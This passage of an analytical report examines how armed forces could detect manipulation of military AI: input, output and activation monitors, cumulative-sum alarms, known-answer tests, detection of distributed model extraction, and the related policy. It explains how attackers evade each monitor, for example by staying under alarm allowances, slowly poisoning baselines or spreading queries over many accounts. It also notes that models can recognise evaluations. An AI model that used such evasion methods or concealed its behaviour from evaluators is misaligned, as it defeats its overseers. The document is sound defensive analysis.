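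When the brigade finds a miss, the chance that enemy interference caused it is 10 in 109, or about 9%. An analyst who assumes ordinary error will therefore usually be right. This is one reason manipulation can continue for a long time even when the analysts are competent.

Investigators can do better than guess if they have the right evidence. They can run the stored photograph through an earlier version of the detector, or have someone examine the launcher for unusual markings. But a web page may have changed since the model retrieved it, and a language model may give a different answer the second time. Even physical evidence can leave the purpose unclear, as with the tyres on Russian bombers. Manipulation is by definition deliberate, so showing that something unusual changed the output does not prove an attack.

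### Attribution and escalation

Attribution means working out who was responsible for an attack. A state that wrongly blames an enemy for its own software's failure may retaliate against a country that did nothing. If it mistakes an attack for a software fault, it may fix the wrong thing and leave the enemy free to attack the same way again.

Suppose investigators have a test that detects 90% of attacks and wrongly reports an attack in 5% of ordinary misses. Applied to the brigade's 109 missed launchers, it would correctly identify nine attacks and report about five more that never happened. More than a third of the attacks it reported would be false alarms. The test also would not show which enemy was responsible. Kunertova similarly writes that the effects of cyber attacks in general can be hard to assess and attribute as they happen. Participants in her workshop thought complex AI would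 make intent harder to judge and let attackers plausibly deny responsibility.

*Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026), a RAND Europe study for the British foreign ministry, examines how attacks on AI in armed forces and critical infrastructure could affect escalation, attribution, trust and the credibility of states' threats and promises. It warns that such attacks could undermine strategic stability, broadly the condition in which rival states have little reason to start or widen a war. According to the study, research on AI and stability has mostly considered systems that work, so proposals for international rules rarely address what happens when someone disrupts the systems.

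Homeland Security News Wire argues that a state that poisons data only to fool an opponent's targeting system could unintentionally cause civilian deaths or a wider conflict. For example, an enemy might fake a launcher at an empty farm to make the brigade waste a missile, and the detector might then find the same pattern at a farm where people live.

Kunertova's workshop provides some evidence that the use of AI would not in itself make states respond more violently. Participants considered a fast, lethal attack on the Baltic region by a large number of AI-enabled drones. For an immediate response, they preferred diplomacy and electronic warfare, and they concluded that the choice of target, the damage and the casualties mattered more than whether the attacker had used AI. But everyone in the scenario knew that an attack had taken place, so the workshop is less informative about a crisis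 in which a commander must decide whether a false warning came from an enemy or from the software.

Time pressure makes that decision harder. The participants noted that leaders in a hurry may rely more on AI outputs that an enemy has compromised, without understanding where the unexpected inputs came from. Kunertova recommends that NATO avoid both paralysis and escalation by agreeing in advance on what would trigger a response and delegating authority to commanders when time is short. This could help in a real attack, but it could also lead a commander to act before anyone knows whether the data was sound. She is more hopeful about the longer term. In the future she considers most likely, better engineering and training shorten the time needed to detect and attribute interference.

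Secrecy creates a related problem when a force's own system fails. Kunertova recommends that NATO deter attackers by keeping its sensitive AI systems a "black box" to them, while preserving accountability inside the alliance. An enemy who doesn't understand a system will have more trouble manipulating it, but will also find it harder to believe that the system made a mistake. Had US forces boarded the Chinese ship, Washington would have had to persuade Beijing that a chatbot's error was the reason, and the most convincing evidence would have included secret signals intelligence.

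## Monitoring a system in operation

Software can check every output of a running system, which no analyst has time to do. A monitor is a program that measures something about the system and raises an alarm when the measurement meets a preset condition. Its false alarm rate is the share of untampered cases that it flags as tampered.

Monitoring of deployed AI is still immature. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards institute NIST, drew on 87 papers and three workshops with outside experts and federal agencies. The participants agreed that deployed systems need monitoring, but there were few validated methods and little common terminology. One unsolved problem was detecting drift, a change over time in a system's inputs or performance, whatever its cause.

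The brigade could monitor seven things, and each leaves the enemy some way around it.

| Signal | Alarm rule | Can catch | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs: how far an image or text lies from the training data | Further away than 99% of clean inputs | Tyres on a wing, a large printed patch | Small alterations, plausible false reports |
| Outputs: the share of each label per week | A share leaves its usual range | An update that turns many launchers into buses | One launcher hidden on one day |
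| Activations: the score from a linear probe | Above a limit set on clean inputs | A backdoor like those used to build the probe | Unforeseen behaviour, accurate summaries of false reports |
| Disagreement between the detector and an independent sensor | A running total passes a limit | A patch that fools the camera but not the radar | A decoy that fools both |
| Known answers: the share of inserted test cases answered correctly | Fewer correct than chance would explain | Altered weights that lower accuracy generally | A backdoor whose trigger is in none of the test cases |
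| Queries: their volume and content across accounts | A group of accounts more alike than ordinary groups | Automated copying of a model | Copying disguised as ordinary use |
| Logs of what users and agents do | An action breaks a fixed rule | A stolen account, an agent sending data to a forbidden address | Planted text and disguised objects, which need no login |

### Inputs, outputs and activations

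Software can measure how unusual a photograph is by turning it into a list of numbers that describes its content and computing the distance to the nearest training images. A photograph of a bomber covered in tyres might lie far from all of them, but so might one of an ordinary truck in the first snow of the year. The National Academies warn that models cannot reliably recognise data unlike their training data. They add that inputs also drift slowly as landscapes change or dirt builds up on a sensor, and that even an update to the sensor's software can shift them. An enemy who makes only small changes to an image may keep it within the normal range, and Tramèr's theorem gives reason to doubt claims that a filter can reliably catch such changes.

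Changes in outputs are easier to measure, but a single overall figure can hide the change that matters. One common measure compares the usual share of each label, pᵢ, with this week's share, qᵢ:

distance = ½ × Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

Suppose the detector's boxes are usually 60% trucks, 35% buses and 5% launchers. In a week with 60% trucks, 39% buses and 1% launchers, the distance from this mix is 4 percentage points. It is also 4 points in a week with 64% trucks, 31% buses and 5% launchers. The second week may simply have had more trucks on the road, but in the first week the launchers' share fell by four-fifths. A monitor should therefore track launchers separately, and perhaps separately for each district.

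Even then, the launchers may simply have left. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a review of monitoring techniques, notes that detecting drift does not establish its cause or consequences.

Probes on a model's activations can run alongside the model with little extra computation, but installing them requires access to its internal workings. If the model runs on a supplier's servers, the brigade depends on the supplier to install them. A probe also detects nothing wrong when a language model faithfully summarises a planted report, because the model is working normally.

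### Adding up small disagreements

Suppose the drone also carries a radar, and software records each day the share of objects on which the camera's detector and the radar disagree. They normally disagree on 4% of objects, because of bad weather and ordinary mistakes. If an enemy starts using printed patches that fool only the camera, the share of disagreements will rise.

An alarm for any single bad day would have to be set high enough to ignore ordinary bad days. If the limit were 9%, a steady rise to 7% would never reach it. A cumulative-sum alarm, a method that dates from 1954, instead adds up the daily excess:

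S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − μ − k)

Here x_t is the disagreement on day t and μ is its normal level. The allowance k stops small fluctuations from adding up, and the maximum with zero stops a run of days with low disagreement from offsetting later increases. The total S starts at zero. In this example, μ is 4, k is 1 and the alarm sounds when S goes above 5, all in percentage points.

If disagreement rises to 7, each day adds 7 − 4 − 1 = 2 to the total, which reaches 6 on the third day and sets off the alarm. If an attacker holds disagreement at 5, each day adds 5 − 4 − 1 = 0, and the alarm never sounds.

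The rule still limits how much the attacker can do. Over T days without an alarm, the total excess over the normal level can't be more than

k × T + 5

That is 35 percentage points over 30 days. If the software compares 1,000 objects a day, the attacker can cause at most 350 extra disagreements in a month, which is more than enough to hide ten launchers.

Holding the figure at exactly 5 would be hard, because the attacker would have to know how many disagreements the weather had already caused that day. Suppose instead that the attacker raises the average to 5 and that chance moves the daily figure by about 2 points either way (a standard deviation of 2, with each day independent). The alarm will then sound after about two weeks on average, but it will also sound about once every ten weeks when nobody is interfering. Halving k to 0.5 shortens the average time to detection to about eight days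 but increases false alarms to about one every four weeks.

A detection limit also has to allow for the largest normal disturbance. *Covert System Identification Under Timing Constraints* (2026) shows this for attacks on a machine's control system. The alarm limit was the highest total seen in normal running, 317.1, which came from upward swings such as those at start-up. Downward swings had never produced a total above 5.1, but the same limit applied to them, so an attacker who pushed the readings down had about 60 times as much room as normal running required. The paper suggests calibrating start-up and steady running separately. The brigade could likewise set separate limits for clear days and snow, so that an enemy could not use the allowance for snow on a clear day.

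*Sequential Testing on Complex and High Dimensional Data Streams* (2026) applied a cumulative-sum alarm to an autoencoder's errors on computer network traffic. Each trial had 50 steps of normal traffic followed by 150 steps of an attack. The alarm missed no attacks, took an average of 18.5 steps to detect one, and sounded before the attack began in 1.2% of trials. If that rate held in continuous use, there would be a false alarm about every 4,200 steps, or roughly every three days if a step lasted a minute. The comparison methods did worse. One used a threshold so low that it kept sounding early, and another used a threshold so high that it missed the attack.

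The same method can monitor language models. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) adds up the model's uncertainty across the fragments of a prompt. In one example, it flagged a fluent attack that a method based on averages over short stretches of text had missed. *SafeDream* (2026) adds up a risk score over the turns of a conversation, because each message in a long attack may look harmless. Either approach might miss a planted news report about a bus depot, since the report contains no odd text or harmful request.

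### Why similar models fail together

A second detector that analyses the same photographs is cheaper than a radar, but detectors trained on similar images tend to learn the same features and shortcuts. Their decision boundaries are therefore similar, and an alteration that pushes an image across one often pushes it across the other.

This weakens the cumulative-sum alarm. Suppose an enemy's patches make the first detector miss another 3% of objects. If the second detector finds all of these, disagreement rises from 4% to 7% and the alarm sounds on the third day. If the second detector also misses two-thirds of them, disagreement rises only to 5% and the alarm never sounds, even though the attack is equally harmful.

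The best cross-check uses a second sensor that works on a different physical principle from the first and runs software from another source. Operators should still check that the two do not share anything later in the processing chain, such as a clock or map coordinates, that an enemy could alter to mislead both.

### Questions with known answers

The brigade could also insert old photographs of launchers into the live stream and count how many the detector finds. Suppose it normally finds 90 of every 100. In a test of 100 photographs, it will find 82 or fewer by chance about 1% of the time, so 82 is a reasonable alarm threshold. If someone has altered the weights so that the detector finds only 75% of launchers, the same test will trigger the alarm about 96% of the time. To test the language model, the brigade could insert a record of a launcher and check whether it appears in the summary.

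These tests catch general damage but not a patch lying on a real launcher in the border district, because the patch is not in the old photographs. They also fail if the model or the attacker can recognise a test. Rao and colleagues note that researchers have found models that detect when they are being evaluated. Test cases should therefore look like ordinary work and arrive at random times. The software must also reliably remove them before anyone acts on them, or the brigade could fire a missile on the basis of a photograph from last year.

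The National Academies recommend a similar exercise for the monitor, in which testers use a simulated backdoor to make the model fail and check that the monitor detects the failure.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose the brigade's systems produce 100,000 outputs, of which an enemy has manipulated 10. A monitor detects 99% of manipulated outputs and has a false alarm rate of 1%. It will raise

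- 0.99 × 10 = 9.9 real alarms
- 0.01 × 99,990 = 999.9 false alarms

or about 1,010 alarms, of which about 10 are real. An analyst who takes five minutes over each will need 84 hours to check them, and about 99 of every 100 will turn out to be nothing. After a few hundred false alarms, the analyst may stop looking carefully.

Better detection barely helps, since a monitor that caught all 10 would still raise about 1,000 false alarms. For half the alarms to be real, its designers would have to cut the false alarm rate to about 0.01%, or one in 10,000. Confirming that rate would take about 30,000 clean test cases with no false alarms, by the same arithmetic as for random testing.

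A second monitor can check the first one's alarms. If it is equally accurate and its mistakes are independent of the first one's, about 10 false alarms and 10 real ones will remain. But if half the false alarms come from something that sets off both monitors, such as snow, about 505 false alarms will remain, and 2% of the remaining alarms will be real. The brigade can also look for patterns, because ten odd results from one farm in a week deserve more attention than ten scattered across the district.

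### Watching queries for model theft

An enemy who can send a model many queries can train a copy on its answers, a practice called model extraction. The enemy can then test adversarial patches or planted text on the copy, where the brigade's monitors cannot detect the tests.

A monitor called PRADA looks for attempts to copy a model by measuring the distances between each client's queries. It raises an alarm when these distances no longer follow the bell curve that ordinary use tends to produce. *AI Model Extraction Attacks* (Schwarzer, Loevenich and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when an attacker uses many clients. The researchers, from the defence company Thales and two German universities among others, presented the work at a military communications conference. Their target was a small model that read handwritten digits with 98.4% accuracy, and the attacker had 2,500 queries to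 copy it. PRADA began testing a client only after that client had sent 50 queries.

| Attack and monitor | Share of attack queries flagged | Share of alarms that were real |
|---|---|---|
| One client, judged alone | 46.2% | 100% |
| 400 clients, each judged alone | 0% | – |
| 400 clients, queries pooled | 83.1% | 100% |
| Pooled, with 99% harmless queries mixed in | 99.3% | 1.0% |

Each of the 400 clients sent only six or seven queries, so PRADA never began to test any of them. Using 52 clients would have been enough to keep each below 50 queries. Pooling the clients' queries restored detection until the attacker mixed in harmless ones.

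Attack queries make up 1% of the mixed stream, and a monitor that flagged every query would get nearly the same result as the 99.3% in the last row, so that figure is not evidence of success. At most, the defenders would learn that an attack was under way, but not which queries to block. Schwarzer and colleagues call such a system unusable in operations.

The experiment shows that judging each client alone is a mistake, but it used a handwriting model, which is far easier to copy than a large detector or language model. Copying one of those larger models would take many more queries and therefore more clients. On a classified network, where every account belongs to a known person, collecting even 52 accounts could be difficult.

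Companies that sell access to language models face this problem on a much larger scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic said it linked the accounts mainly through network addresses and request metadata. In one campaign it also found shared payment methods and coordinated timing. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it. These claims are Anthropic's own, and its figures cover only the campaigns it found.

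On 8 September 2026, the NSA (2026) and two other US agencies issued a joint warning about such campaigns. Defense One (2026) reported that the agencies named six Chinese companies and said these companies sent their requests through multiple pathways. According to CyberInsider, the agencies told providers to look for signs like new accounts that immediately reach their usage limits and automated activity around the clock. The agencies also said that the operators automatically removed identifying metadata, which would make accounts harder to link.

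If that link is gone, only the queries remain. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, tested how much they reveal, using real conversations with a chatbot. The monitor works in weekly steps:

1. It summarises the topics of each account's queries and compares them with the previous four weeks' traffic.
2. It looks for a group of accounts whose queries differ from normal in the same direction.
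3. It compares the group's score with the highest scores from past weeks and raises an alarm if it is unusually high.

Comparing with past groups matters because ordinary users also act alike, as when hundreds of students ask about the same homework. Khilar developed the method on one set of weeks, finalized the design, and then tested it once on 17 later weeks. The simulated thieves had 50 accounts, each no busier than a typical user's. When they sent questions from an existing collection of mathematics problems, three versions of the monitor caught them in 86% to 100% of weeks, with about 2% false alarms. Monitors that judged each account alone had caught almost none in the earlier weeks.

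When the thieves copied half of their queries from ordinary users, two of the three versions of the monitor caught nothing. The third still caught them in 50% to 96% of weeks, depending on the setup. It measures only whether the accounts differ from normal in the same direction, not how far they differ, and the copied queries do not change that direction much. The hardest campaign to detect used only real users' questions and picked more of the useful ones. The monitor caught it in at most 4% of weeks, but a small model trained on the answers improved much less than one trained on answers from the easily detected campaign. The best campaign that escaped every monitor gave 42% of the improvement from the easily detected one. These improvement results come from one small model and one mathematics test.

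Khilar also derives how long a monitor must wait for enough evidence. If the weekly scores are independent, the best possible test needs on average about

ln(1/α) ÷ D weeks

where α is the accepted chance of a false alarm and D measures how different the weekly scores are with and without a campaign. At α = 1% and D = 1, that is 4.6 weeks. An attacker who halves D doubles the wait to 9.2 weeks but doesn't become invisible. The cumulative-sum alarm has a blind spot at 5 because its designers chose an allowance of 1. A test that used every small difference would eventually find that attacker too, provided the defenders knew the normal level exactly.

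Khilar's negative results matter most for armed forces. In the main tests, the 50 thieves held at least 14% of the accounts. When their share was 2.5% or less, no version of the monitor caught them reliably while keeping false alarms low. Fifty accounts among GenAI.mil's 1.7 million users would be a share of 0.003%. The monitor also can't distinguish theft from testing, and it usually raised an alarm when a simulated customer ran a standard mathematics test from ten accounts.

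Some thieves forward real customers' questions to the model and keep the answers. Khilar cites a later Anthropic report on one such operation, which sent almost 300,000 requests in ten days through 5,380 accounts, or about six per account per day. A monitor that checks only queries cannot identify the thieves' questions if they are exactly what real users would ask.

*FlowGuard* (2026) instead evaluates each query by its content, without any record of the sender, so an attacker gains nothing by spreading queries over many clients. It would have the same difficulty with real customers' questions.

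### Logs of users and agents

The integrator can use fixed rules, without statistics, to raise an alarm whenever an agent requests records outside its case or the hash of the model file changes without an approved update. Such alarms are rarely false because the rules specify exactly what is forbidden. However, they do not detect a hijacked agent that stays within its permissions, and a request to send a drone to the wrong end of the district may look normal.

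Access logs also don't record attacks that need no access, such as the planted web page that Allahbakhsh and colleagues describe. Investigators who find no suspicious login therefore can't conclude that nobody interfered.

To investigate such a case, they need a copy of what the model received as well as a record of who used it. For the farm, they need the original photograph, the web pages as they were when the fusion software fetched them, the full prompt, the model's version and its answer. They also need a shared case number to link the records that the drone unit, the imagery agency and the software integrator each keep separately. Rao and colleagues list logging across distributed infrastructure as an open problem.

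### Attacks on the monitor

Every monitor adds software, data and permissions that an enemy can also attack. In Khilar's tests, the most damaging attack was on the record of normal behaviour. When a campaign of theft grew slowly through the weeks used to set the alarm limits, the monitor learned to treat the theft as normal. The most robust version's detection rate fell from 98% to 32%, and the other two fell to 2% and zero.

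The brigade's cumulative-sum alarm has the same weakness if its software updates μ every month to the previous month's average. If an enemy holds disagreement at 5% for the first month, μ becomes 5. The enemy can then raise disagreement to 6% the next month and 7% the month after, a level that would have set off the original alarm in three days. Khilar advises keeping a frozen copy of the baseline beside the updated one. The frozen copy will become outdated as seasons change, but a growing gap between the two is a reason to investigate.

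An enemy can also choose what the monitor finds. In another of Khilar's tests, the thieves gave their most distinctive queries to five of the 50 accounts, and an earlier version of the monitor flagged those five and none of the other 45. If a monitor is flooded with false alarms, as in the mixed-traffic experiment, its operators may switch it off. If the monitor is a language model, the comment that hijacked the first model may hijack the monitor too. The logs also gather prompts, images and intelligence reports in one place, which makes them worth stealing.

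An enemy cannot prepare for a defender's random choices. Khilar proposes slowing down a suspicious group of accounts at random times and checking whether their work moves to other accounts. A slow build-up of theft cannot distort the result, because the defender picks the times. In simulations, the method caught every campaign that moved its work, but it also flagged legitimate teams with backup accounts 82% to 98% of the time.

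### What should follow an alarm

Since most alarms may be false, the first response should take little effort. The software can hold back the flagged result and show an analyst the original photograph, which takes a few minutes. If several alarms point to the same model or source, or the cumulative total passes its limit, the brigade has reason to take further action.

Isolation means cutting the suspect part off from the rest of the system. The National Academies recommend dividing networks into segments so that corruption in one doesn't spread to others. These barriers also slow down model updates and the use of operational data for retraining. In the brigade's case, the fusion software would stop accepting the detector's boxes, and nobody would use them as training data. Before changing anything, the staff should save the weights, inputs and logs, since restarting the system may erase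 the evidence. They should also warn other units that use the same model.

The brigade then has to decide which past results to distrust. With a cumulative-sum alarm, the last day the total stood at zero is a rough estimate of when the trouble began. If the alarm sounds on day three after a steady rise, the brigade needs to recheck every target since day one, including any a commander has already approved.

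Reverting to an earlier model works if a recent update caused the problem. It does nothing against false reports, and little against an adversarial patch that fools both versions. If a backdoor came with the base model, the earlier version has it too.

If no model is trustworthy, people have to check the photographs themselves. At a minute per photograph, three analysts working eight hours each can check 1,440 of the day's 5,000, or 29%. The brigade would have to decide beforehand which roads and farms to cover first, and its analysts would need regular practice without the detector.

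Software can also take over automatically when an AI system's output exceeds fixed limits, as in the watchdog systems the National Academies describe. This suits a drone that strays out of its permitted area, because the limit is clear and the safe action, such as flying home, is simple. No such limit exists for a summary that leaves out a launcher. An enemy who knows what triggers the watchdog can also set it off just before moving the launchers, so that it shuts off the brigade's detector.

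## Whether armed forces carry out this monitoring

Someone has to install these monitors, check their alarms and keep their baselines current. Armed forces have published far more about their plans for this monitoring than about what they actually do. Their rules also tend to focus on whether a system still performs well, a narrower question than whether an enemy is interfering with it. A detector can keep its usual accuracy while an enemy hides ten launchers a year from it.

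### The Responsible AI tenets

The Pentagon calls its approach to making AI safe and trustworthy "Responsible AI." It adopted ethical principles in February 2020, and in May 2021 the deputy secretary issued a memo with six tenets for putting them into practice. One tenet is about earning the trust of the people who use AI in combat. It calls for testing that includes real-time monitoring, measures of a model's confidence and feedback from users.

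The tenets are not binding. Alissa Czyz of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, told NPR in an interview published by KJZZ that the document is a memo and "not a department instruction". She said the department had signalled that its staff should implement it.

A plan that followed in 2022 assigned each of its 64 lines of effort to a part of the department. The Pentagon's AI office provides guidance and policy, while the armed services and defence agencies do most of the work. So if the brigade's detector were American, the organisation that owned it would have to arrange the monitoring.

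The tenet's wording suggests monitoring for performance. GAO, quoted by HSToday, likewise wrote that deployed AI needs continuous monitoring to make sure that new data are "not negatively affecting performance". Such monitoring would probably miss a backdoor or a single planted report.

### What GAO asked, and whom

The best public evidence on practice is GAO's report *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026. GAO surveyed ten Pentagon components (services, agencies and commands) and asked each about one AI project. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) lists them as the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force, Marine Corps, Special Operations Command, Cyber Command and three defence agencies. One of the three agencies is the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which produces Maven's vision models.

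Press accounts differ over who answered. KJZZ describes ten officials involved in building ten weapons and tools, while EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) and ExecutiveGov describe ten components. Both can be right, because an official has to answer on a component's behalf. Each answer is therefore one office's account of one project, not an inspection of the system. The Army's answer, for example, does not cover everything the Army runs.

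Seven of the ten respondents said that someone would continuously monitor their system's outputs after deployment, and the other three said they did not know, according to EconoTimes. Four said that their project's requirements did not align with the tenets. Six had identified risks in using the system in operations, and four had not.

"Don't know" is weaker evidence than "no", because Czyz said that some of the projects were at an early stage, and a respondent may not have been the person who would arrange the monitoring. But the seven positive answers are weak evidence too, since they describe an intention. They don't establish that anyone was monitoring a system already in use, or that the planned monitoring would look for manipulation. An office that planned only to count its detector's mistakes once a week could have answered yes.

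The survey ran from 12 June to 14 August 2025, so the answers predate both Hegseth's order to become an "AI-first" force and the war with Iran. However, GAO updated its summaries of the projects until March 2026.

### What ten cases can support

GAO cautions that its results do not generalise to the whole department. Officials had counted 378 AI projects by February 2026 and thought the true number was probably higher, so the survey covered less than 3% of them. GAO also did not choose the cases at random, which could make the department look better or worse than it is.

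Even a random sample of ten would be too small to estimate the total precisely. If three of the ten respondents didn't know, the share across the department could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65% (a 95% confidence interval).

Among ten selected cases, three offices with a military AI project could not say in the summer of 2025 whether anyone would monitor it after fielding. Monitoring was therefore not yet a settled part of every project, though these cases do not establish how common it was across the department.

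### The people behind the policy

According to the AI office's records, 29 of the 64 planned efforts (45%) were still incomplete in April 2026, about four years after the Pentagon issued the plan. Each effort counts equally in this figure, and it is not clear from it how much of the unfinished work concerns monitoring.

The council in which components discuss Responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, a gap that covered most of the survey period. Officials blamed other priorities, including guidance on generative AI. Four components told GAO that during the gap they had run into problems that collaboration could have eased. The Air Force, for example, had trouble learning about other components' practices while it built its own oversight structure. The council has met since, but it has no charter that sets its duties or how often it must meet.

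The division that runs the programme had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, and officials said they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation. The division is supposed to provide the tools and advice that components need, not to monitor the 378 projects itself. Bot Mutiny reported that a Marine Corps respondent told GAO that Responsible AI tools were not available in the classified environment. Marines had been using Maven in that environment.

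GAO recommended a charter for the council and action on staffing, and the Pentagon agreed to both by email. It had done neither by 22 October, according to KJZZ, and did not answer NPR's question about when it would. Both steps might help a project office that wants to monitor its system, but they would not require any office to do so.

### Laws and military rules

Congress has addressed manipulation more specifically than the tenets do. The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025, requires the Pentagon to write a department-wide policy on the cyber security of AI. The policy must address threats such as model tampering, prompt injection and supply-chain attacks, and set standards for monitoring systems for unauthorised manipulation. Another provision calls for security requirements that the Pentagon can write into contracts with AI developers.

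This comes closest to a legal duty to look for manipulation. But the duty falls first on the department, which must write the policy, and applies to the office in charge of a detector only through that policy. Congress did not specify which monitors to use or how many false alarms to accept.

Two other sections of the act create bodies that could influence monitoring later. Section 1533 sets up a team to develop a standard framework for assessing AI models, which Rosen and Anderson-Samways cite in their memo for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. Section 1535 creates a committee of senior leaders to study and plan for advanced AI, including how adversaries might use it, but the committee is not tasked with checking systems in service. ARI, an advocacy group that supported the provisions, writes in *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA* that the committee must report to Congress by the beginning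 of 2027.

The Pentagon's 2025 guide to AI cyber security risk helps staff apply the department's existing security procedure to AI. Under that procedure, an official authorises a system before it goes into use, and staff then keep checking that its security controls work. These checks might reveal a stolen account or an altered weights file. They are less suited to detecting a patch on a launcher's roof, because the patch doesn't breach any security control.

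Britain's main policy is JSP 936, a Ministry of Defence directive published in November 2024 that applies the ministry's ethical principles across the life of an AI system. The reliability principle requires staff to keep reviewing whether a system performs within acceptable limits, and requires systems to be secure. The directive therefore explicitly requires performance monitoring, but a search for manipulation would come under the broader security requirement. The ministry's later progress report, *Laying the Groundwork Responsible AI Senior Officers Report 2025* (2025), describes "groundwork" for organisational change, which is evidence more of preparation than of monitoring systems in use.

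NATO adopted an AI strategy in 2021 and revised it in 2024. Members agreed to test AI for safety, security and robustness throughout its life, and to be able to detect unintended behaviour and switch a system off. They also agreed to try to protect their AI from interference, manipulation and sabotage. These are political commitments, which each member carries out through its own rules.

| Rule | Standing | Performance monitoring | Monitoring for manipulation |
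|---|---|---|---|
| US Responsible AI tenets, 2021 | Memo | Yes, in real time | Only indirectly |
| US defence authorisation act, fiscal 2026 | Law, addressed to the department | Not the main aim of the security provisions | Yes, through a policy the department must write |
| Pentagon guide to AI cyber security risk, 2025 | Guidance | Not its main aim | Checks on security controls |
| UK JSP 936, 2024 | Ministry directive | Yes | Under general security duties |
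| NATO AI strategy, 2021 and 2024 | Political commitment | Testing throughout a system's life | A promise of protection, with no set method |

Outsiders know much less about Chinese practice. In a December 2021 position paper on military AI, China's government said that states should strengthen their ability to assess and control the technology, keep data secure, and let people stop a weapon at any time. The paper was addressed to other governments and is not an order to Chinese forces. China has no public counterpart to GAO, so outsiders cannot compare such statements with practice or tell whether Chinese units monitor their models better or worse than American ones.

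### Whether assurance slows fielding

Assurance means the testing, review and monitoring that give people grounds to rely on a system. In a January 2026 speech, Hegseth called it unacceptable that Pentagon staffing and committee cycles take months or years. His argument has some merit when a review delays a useful tool. If a detector finds launchers that analysts miss, some will go unfound every week it is delayed. An enemy that skips such reviews may also field its own system first.

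GAO argues that assurance speeds up adoption. The Pentagon's 2022 plan relied on the same reasoning, that people hesitate less to use a system they trust. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Military Times that "Responsible AI should be considered the same as operationally effective AI", which implies that fielding a system sooner saves no time if it fails in combat.

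An earlier GAO review of weapons testing in general gives this argument some support. GAO compared Pentagon policy with the practices of companies that bring complex products to market quickly, and found that these companies involve testers early, test repeatedly and keep asking users for feedback. But they differ from the Pentagon in many ways, so the comparison cannot show how much of their speed comes from testing. MeriTalk reported that the Pentagon agreed with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one.

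Maven's growth fits poorly with GAO's argument. Its user numbers grew about fivefold in 16 months while the Responsible AI division was mostly vacant and its plan unfinished, so weak assurance evidently did not prevent rapid adoption. However, user numbers do not show whether people's trust was well founded, and one serious failure could make units abandon a tool they had adopted quickly. Senators Jack Reed, Mark Warner and Chris Coons wrote on 21 September that they were increasingly concerned that defence agencies had put acceleration ahead of "effective governance".

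The disagreement is mostly about checks before fielding. If the imagery agency runs a new detector beside the old one for a week before releasing it, the brigade waits a week. Monitoring after release doesn't delay the brigade, because it runs while the detector is in use. It does take staff time, and it may require access to the model that the supplier never agreed to provide. An armed force that wants to move fast would therefore benefit from settling the terms of monitoring in the contract.

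### Monitorability as a condition of purchase

A system is monitorable if its buyer can obtain the information needed to tell whether it is working as intended. Rosen and Anderson-Samways propose that the Pentagon require monitorability in a department-wide standard for buying decision support systems. Suppliers would have to show that their systems resist manipulation and reliably follow the intent of commanders and operators. The standard could require the records of a model's reasoning and the declarations of what a supplier cannot interpret, both described earlier.

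The proposal addresses a problem that components already report. According to Bot Mutiny, an Air Force respondent told GAO that industry partners' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics. A force can choose another supplier before it signs a contract, but it has little leverage to demand more information once it depends on the model.

The Pentagon already uses procurement to shape AI models. Hegseth's January strategy made "model objectivity" a primary procurement criterion and called for models without usage policies that might limit lawful military use. A monitorability standard would also work through procurement, but for a different purpose.

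Rosen and Anderson-Samways do not set out tests or thresholds, and without them "monitorable" would be too vague to enforce. For the brigade's detector, a contract might require the supplier to

- allow government software to read the model's activations,
- record every input, output and model version in a form that investigators can replay,
- give notice of any change to the weights or to the software around them, and
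- pass a test in which government staff mix doctored photographs with clean ones.

The last condition has to be stated in numbers. If the contract capped the false alarm rate at 0.1%, the imagery agency would have to run the monitor on about 3,000 clean photographs without a single false alarm to confirm that it met the limit. The contract would also have to state how many of the doctored photographs the monitor must catch, because a monitor that never raised an alarm would meet the false alarm limit.

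A supplier could tune its monitor to a published test, so the agency would have to keep the photographs secret and replace them regularly.

Writing these terms is difficult. In a separate review of how federal agencies buy AI, GAO interviewed officials from five agencies, including the Pentagon, who identified challenges including defining requirements and contract terms, getting access to experts, and testing early and evaluating continuously. A strict standard could also discourage companies that regard their models' inner workings as trade secrets, leaving the Pentagon with fewer suppliers. The Pentagon could reduce that risk by asking for more access to models used for targeting than to those used for office work.

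Rosen and Anderson-Samways also want more money for testing until the section 1533 team finishes its assessment framework. They want operators, commanders and technical staff to be trained in how these systems fail. The training matters because a purchasing standard only makes monitoring possible. A force could buy a detector with every hook and log the contract required and still assign nobody to read the alarms.
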